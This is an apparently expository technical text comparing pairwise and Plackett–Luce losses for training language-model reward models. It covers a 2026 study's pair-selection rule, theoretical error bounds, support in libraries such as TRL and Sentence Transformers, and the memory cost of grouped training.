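*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) left some comparisons out of reward model training because they seemed to cause overfitting. The team asked recent preprint authors to judge AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Each author rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 on qualities including novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The team then trained the reward model on these ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model.

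Five hypotheses $h_1$ to $h_5$ give ten pairs. Bao and colleagues kept only the four pairs with consecutive numbers, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$. They reasoned that if $h_1$ beats $h_2$ and $h_2$ beats $h_3$, the result for $h_1$ and $h_3$ adds nothing. When they included nonconsecutive pairs, training accuracy was about 90% but test accuracy was below 60%. They also dropped ties, which raised accuracy.

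The loss on each remaining pair took the size of the rating gap into account:

$$-\log \sigma(d - c\,m),$$

where $d$ is the preferred hypothesis's score minus the other's, $m$ is the gap between their ratings, and $c$ sets how much the gap matters. With $c = 1$ and a gap of three points, the loss is still 0.69 when the preferred hypothesis scores 3 higher, so training keeps moving the two apart.

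With the four-pair rule and tuned settings, the biology model predicted the scientists' preferences with 69% accuracy for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science model was 64%, 62% and 67% accurate on the same three measures. As a rough benchmark for human consistency, two reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed on which was better 61% of the time.

These results don't show how much the rule helped. Bao and colleagues tried including more pairs, but they reported the outcome in one sentence, without the settings or a matched run on four pairs. In a separate comparison of starting models, Qwen3-14B trained with the four-pair rule reached about 61% test accuracy. If the run with more pairs used similar settings and scored only slightly below 60%, the rule raised test accuracy by just a point or two, and the large difference was in training accuracy.

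Some of the gap between 90% and 60% could also come from the choice of pairs. The test set excluded pairs whose order followed from others, which tend to be easy pairs with very different ratings. A model trained on all pairs would therefore score higher on its training data than on the test set even without memorizing anything. But the judgments are too inconsistent for this to explain all of the 90% accuracy, so the model had probably memorized many of them.

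It's also unclear how the rule worked for three qualities at once. Bao and colleagues described the four pairs as consecutive in each scientist's ranking, but their joint loss used the same pair for all three qualities, and a hypothesis that ranks first for novelty may rank last for feasibility. If the order of $h_1$ to $h_5$ is unrelated to the ranking for one quality, the four comparisons determine only about 1.2 of the other six on average, so most of the comparisons the rule discards for that quality couldn't be inferred from the ones it keeps.

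The result fits the explanation that training on the same hypothesis repeatedly causes overfitting. With all ten pairs, every hypothesis appears in four comparisons, while under the four-pair rule, three appear in two and the others in one. But dropping pairs also reduces the number of updates if the batch size stays the same. Bao and colleagues didn't report whether one scientist's comparisons shared a batch, so their experiment can't show whether grouping all ten would have worked just as well.

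### The Plackett–Luce loss

The Plackett–Luce model, described earlier, treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole series. With responses numbered from best to worst, it is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left[\log\left(\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s_j}\right) - s_i\right].$$

The last response needs no term because nothing is left to choose from. For two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise logistic loss.

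In the worked RankNet example, A, B, C and D had scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0 after one update. The table shows the loss calculation for these scores.

| Labeler's choice | Available responses | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| B | B, C, D | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| C | C, D | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The total loss is 2.41, so the model gave the labeler's ranking a probability of 9%. A model that scored every item equally would give it 1/24, or 4.2%, for a loss of 3.18. Nearly half of the remaining loss comes from the choice of B, which the model scores below C.

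Each response's λ is the sum of the probabilities that the model gave it at every choice where it was available, minus 1 if the labeler ever chose it. When all scores are equal, the λs differ noticeably from those of the summed all-pairs loss:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, summed | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Plackett–Luce | −0.75 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 1.08 |

The all-pairs loss treats the two ends of the ranking alike, while the Plackett–Luce loss pushes the worst response down harder than it pushes the best one up. The difference grows as the ranking gets longer. With nine responses, the best has a λ of −0.89 and the worst 1.83. If a labeler mistakenly puts a good response last, training at first lowers its score about twice as strongly as it would raise the score of a bad response mistakenly put first.

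Developers usually compute the Plackett–Luce loss by scoring the whole group and making one update, because each term needs the scores of several responses. A developer who moves from shuffled pairs to this loss therefore also switches to grouped training, and any improvement could come from the grouping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the loss as a natural fit for training methods that generate and rank several responses to each prompt. It lists as an advantage that the loss uses all the relative differences at once. Grouping all pairs does this too, so the advantage is over training on isolated pairs.

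Ties are harder to handle with the Plackett–Luce formula than with pairs, because the formula requires a strict order. Breaking a tie arbitrarily would train the model on a preference the labeler never expressed. With pairs, a program can drop the comparison between the two tied responses and keep the rest.

### What theory says about the two losses

In their 2023 analysis of InstructGPT's loss, Zhu and colleagues also bounded the error of each method when the true score depends on $d$ known features. They measured error by how far the fitted score differences are from the true ones, taking the root mean square over all pairs in the data. For $n$ rankings of $K$ responses, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they proved that the error is at most proportional to

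$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\text{ for all pairs,} \qquad K^2\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} \;\text{ for Plackett–Luce.}$$

This leaves out a small regularization term and factors that depend on how large the scores can be. Under both bounds, quadrupling the number of rankings halves the error.

The factor $K^2$, which is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine, makes the Plackett–Luce loss look much worse. Zhu and colleagues thought a loose proof was probably the reason. They treated $K$ as a small constant because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cited a recommendation to compare at most seven. InstructGPT's longest rankings exceed that limit.

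Their result for large data sets favors the Plackett–Luce loss. As $n$ grows, the errors of both methods follow a normal distribution centered on zero. The variance of the Plackett–Luce estimate approaches the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much information each ranking provides about the parameters. No well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in the limit, and the all-pairs estimate generally has a higher one. This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, since an upper bound can be far above the actual error. Han and Xu's simulations, described earlier, suggest that the advantage is modest.

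The advantage also depends on labelers choosing from the top down. A labeler might instead pick the worst response first, then the worst of the rest. If the probability of each choice is proportional to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma = e^s$ is the response's strength, every pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the all-pairs loss still finds the right scores. The Plackett–Luce loss would have a small error that more data wouldn't remove. For strengths of 3, 1 and 1, it would estimate the first as about 2.90.

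### Recent comparisons

Newer work gives some support to each loss. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from ranked lists, summarizes two studies. Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model. But when they compared methods trained on the same rankings, one that split the rankings into pairs needed less computation and performed better than one based on the Plackett–Luce probability.

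Xu and Kankanhalli studied what happens when preferences are almost certain. Suppose A and C each beat B with probability 0.99. If A's probability of beating B rises to 0.999, the Bradley–Terry model's predicted probability that A beats C jumps from 0.50 to 0.91. Xu and Kankanhalli found that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models can both be this sensitive, but proved that Plackett–Luce is strictly more robust.

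Neither finding shows which loss would train a better language-model reward model. A fair test would train one model with each loss on the same rankings, with the same prompts in each batch. It would also tune the learning rate separately for each loss, because the two losses produce λs of different sizes.

### What the software does

Widely used tools for training reward models take isolated pairs. One is TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with human feedback and related methods. According to the *TRL documentation*, its `RewardTrainer` takes examples that each contain a chosen and a rejected response. The quick-start example uses a version of the UltraFeedback data set already in this form. A developer who has rankings of four responses can turn each ranking into six examples, but shuffling the examples would spread the pairs from one ranking across an epoch.

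NVIDIA's NeMo RL library represents each example as a list of ranked responses, so its data format could hold an InstructGPT ranking. However, *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* states that reward model training supports only two responses per example, so the trainer couldn't use all the pairs from that ranking as a group.

Open-Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open-source chatbot, supported grouped training in 2023. Its contributor shahules786 shared code for a loss that takes the scores of many responses and the positions where each prompt's responses begin and end. The code forms every pair within a prompt and treats the earlier response in each pair as the better one, so each prompt's responses must be ordered from best to worst.

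The same code includes a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(s_w^2 + s_l^2)$ for each pair, with an adjustable weight. This keeps scores near zero and stops the gap between two responses from growing without limit. With a weight of 0.01, the loss on a single comparison is lowest at a score difference of about 3.9. The penalty also fixes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, since it is smallest when the prompt's scores average zero. A developer who adopted this code would add a second protection against overconfidence along with grouping, so they couldn't credit better results to grouping alone.

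Search tools support groups more often. Sentence Transformers is a library for training models that compare texts, including scorers that read a query and a document together. Its *Losses* page describes `RankNetLoss`, which takes a query, a list of documents and a label for each document. It runs the network once on each document, arranges the scores in a table with one row per query, and computes the differences within each row, ignoring ties and the empty cells in shorter rows.

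The program then averages over all the remaining pairs in the batch, without first averaging within each query. So the library groups comparisons as InstructGPT did, but gives more weight to queries with more pairs.

Sentence Transformers also has a Plackett–Luce loss, `ListMLELoss`. By default it assumes the documents are already in order from most to least relevant, so it treats the order of two tied documents as a real preference. The library recommends `PListMLELoss`, a variant that gives more weight to the choices near the top. For four documents, its default weights for the three choices are 7, 3 and 1. The documentation reports that `LambdaLoss`, which weights pairs by their effect on ranking quality, generally does better than `ListMLELoss` and anecdotally does better than the other losses for lists. The documentation gives no figures for these comparisons, which concern search rather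 than reward models.

### The memory cost of long responses

One reason to prefer isolated pairs is that they need less memory, because the number of node values stored for the backward pass grows with the length of the text. If the values for one prompt and response take 3 GB, a pair needs 6 GB, a ranking of four needs 12 GB and a ranking of nine needs 27 GB. The parameters and Adam's running averages also take memory, but the amount doesn't depend on the number of responses.

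A larger batch doesn't have to take more memory. Each comparison involves only one prompt, so a program can process one prompt at a time, add its gradient to a running total and free the memory before starting on the next. After 64 prompts, it makes a single update. The program then needs enough memory for the longest ranking, rather than for all 576 responses in a batch of 64 rankings of nine.

The two-stage computation from RankNet reduces the memory needed to that of a single response, because once the program has the λs, it can run the network forward and backward on one response at a time. In the example, peak memory falls from 27 GB to 3 GB, half of what an isolated pair needs. The same procedure works for the Plackett–Luce loss, which has its own λs.

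The price is one extra forward pass per response. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the work for each ranking, measured in forward passes, is:

| Method | Four responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped, keeping all node values | 12 | 27 |
| Grouped, one response at a time | 16 | 36 |
| Shuffled pairs | 36 | 216 |

Even the memory-saving version therefore does less than half the work of shuffled training for four responses, and a sixth of it for nine.

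If training uses dropout, which switches off random nodes to reduce overfitting, the program has to switch off the same nodes in both forward passes. Otherwise it would compute the λs from slightly different scores than the ones it is adjusting.

Sentence Transformers offers this two-stage method for a loss that trains a model to pick the right answer from many, but not for `RankNetLoss`. With `RankNetLoss`, users can limit how many documents go through the network at once, but the program keeps the activations for all the documents until the backward pass, so training on a long list of long documents can still run out of memory.
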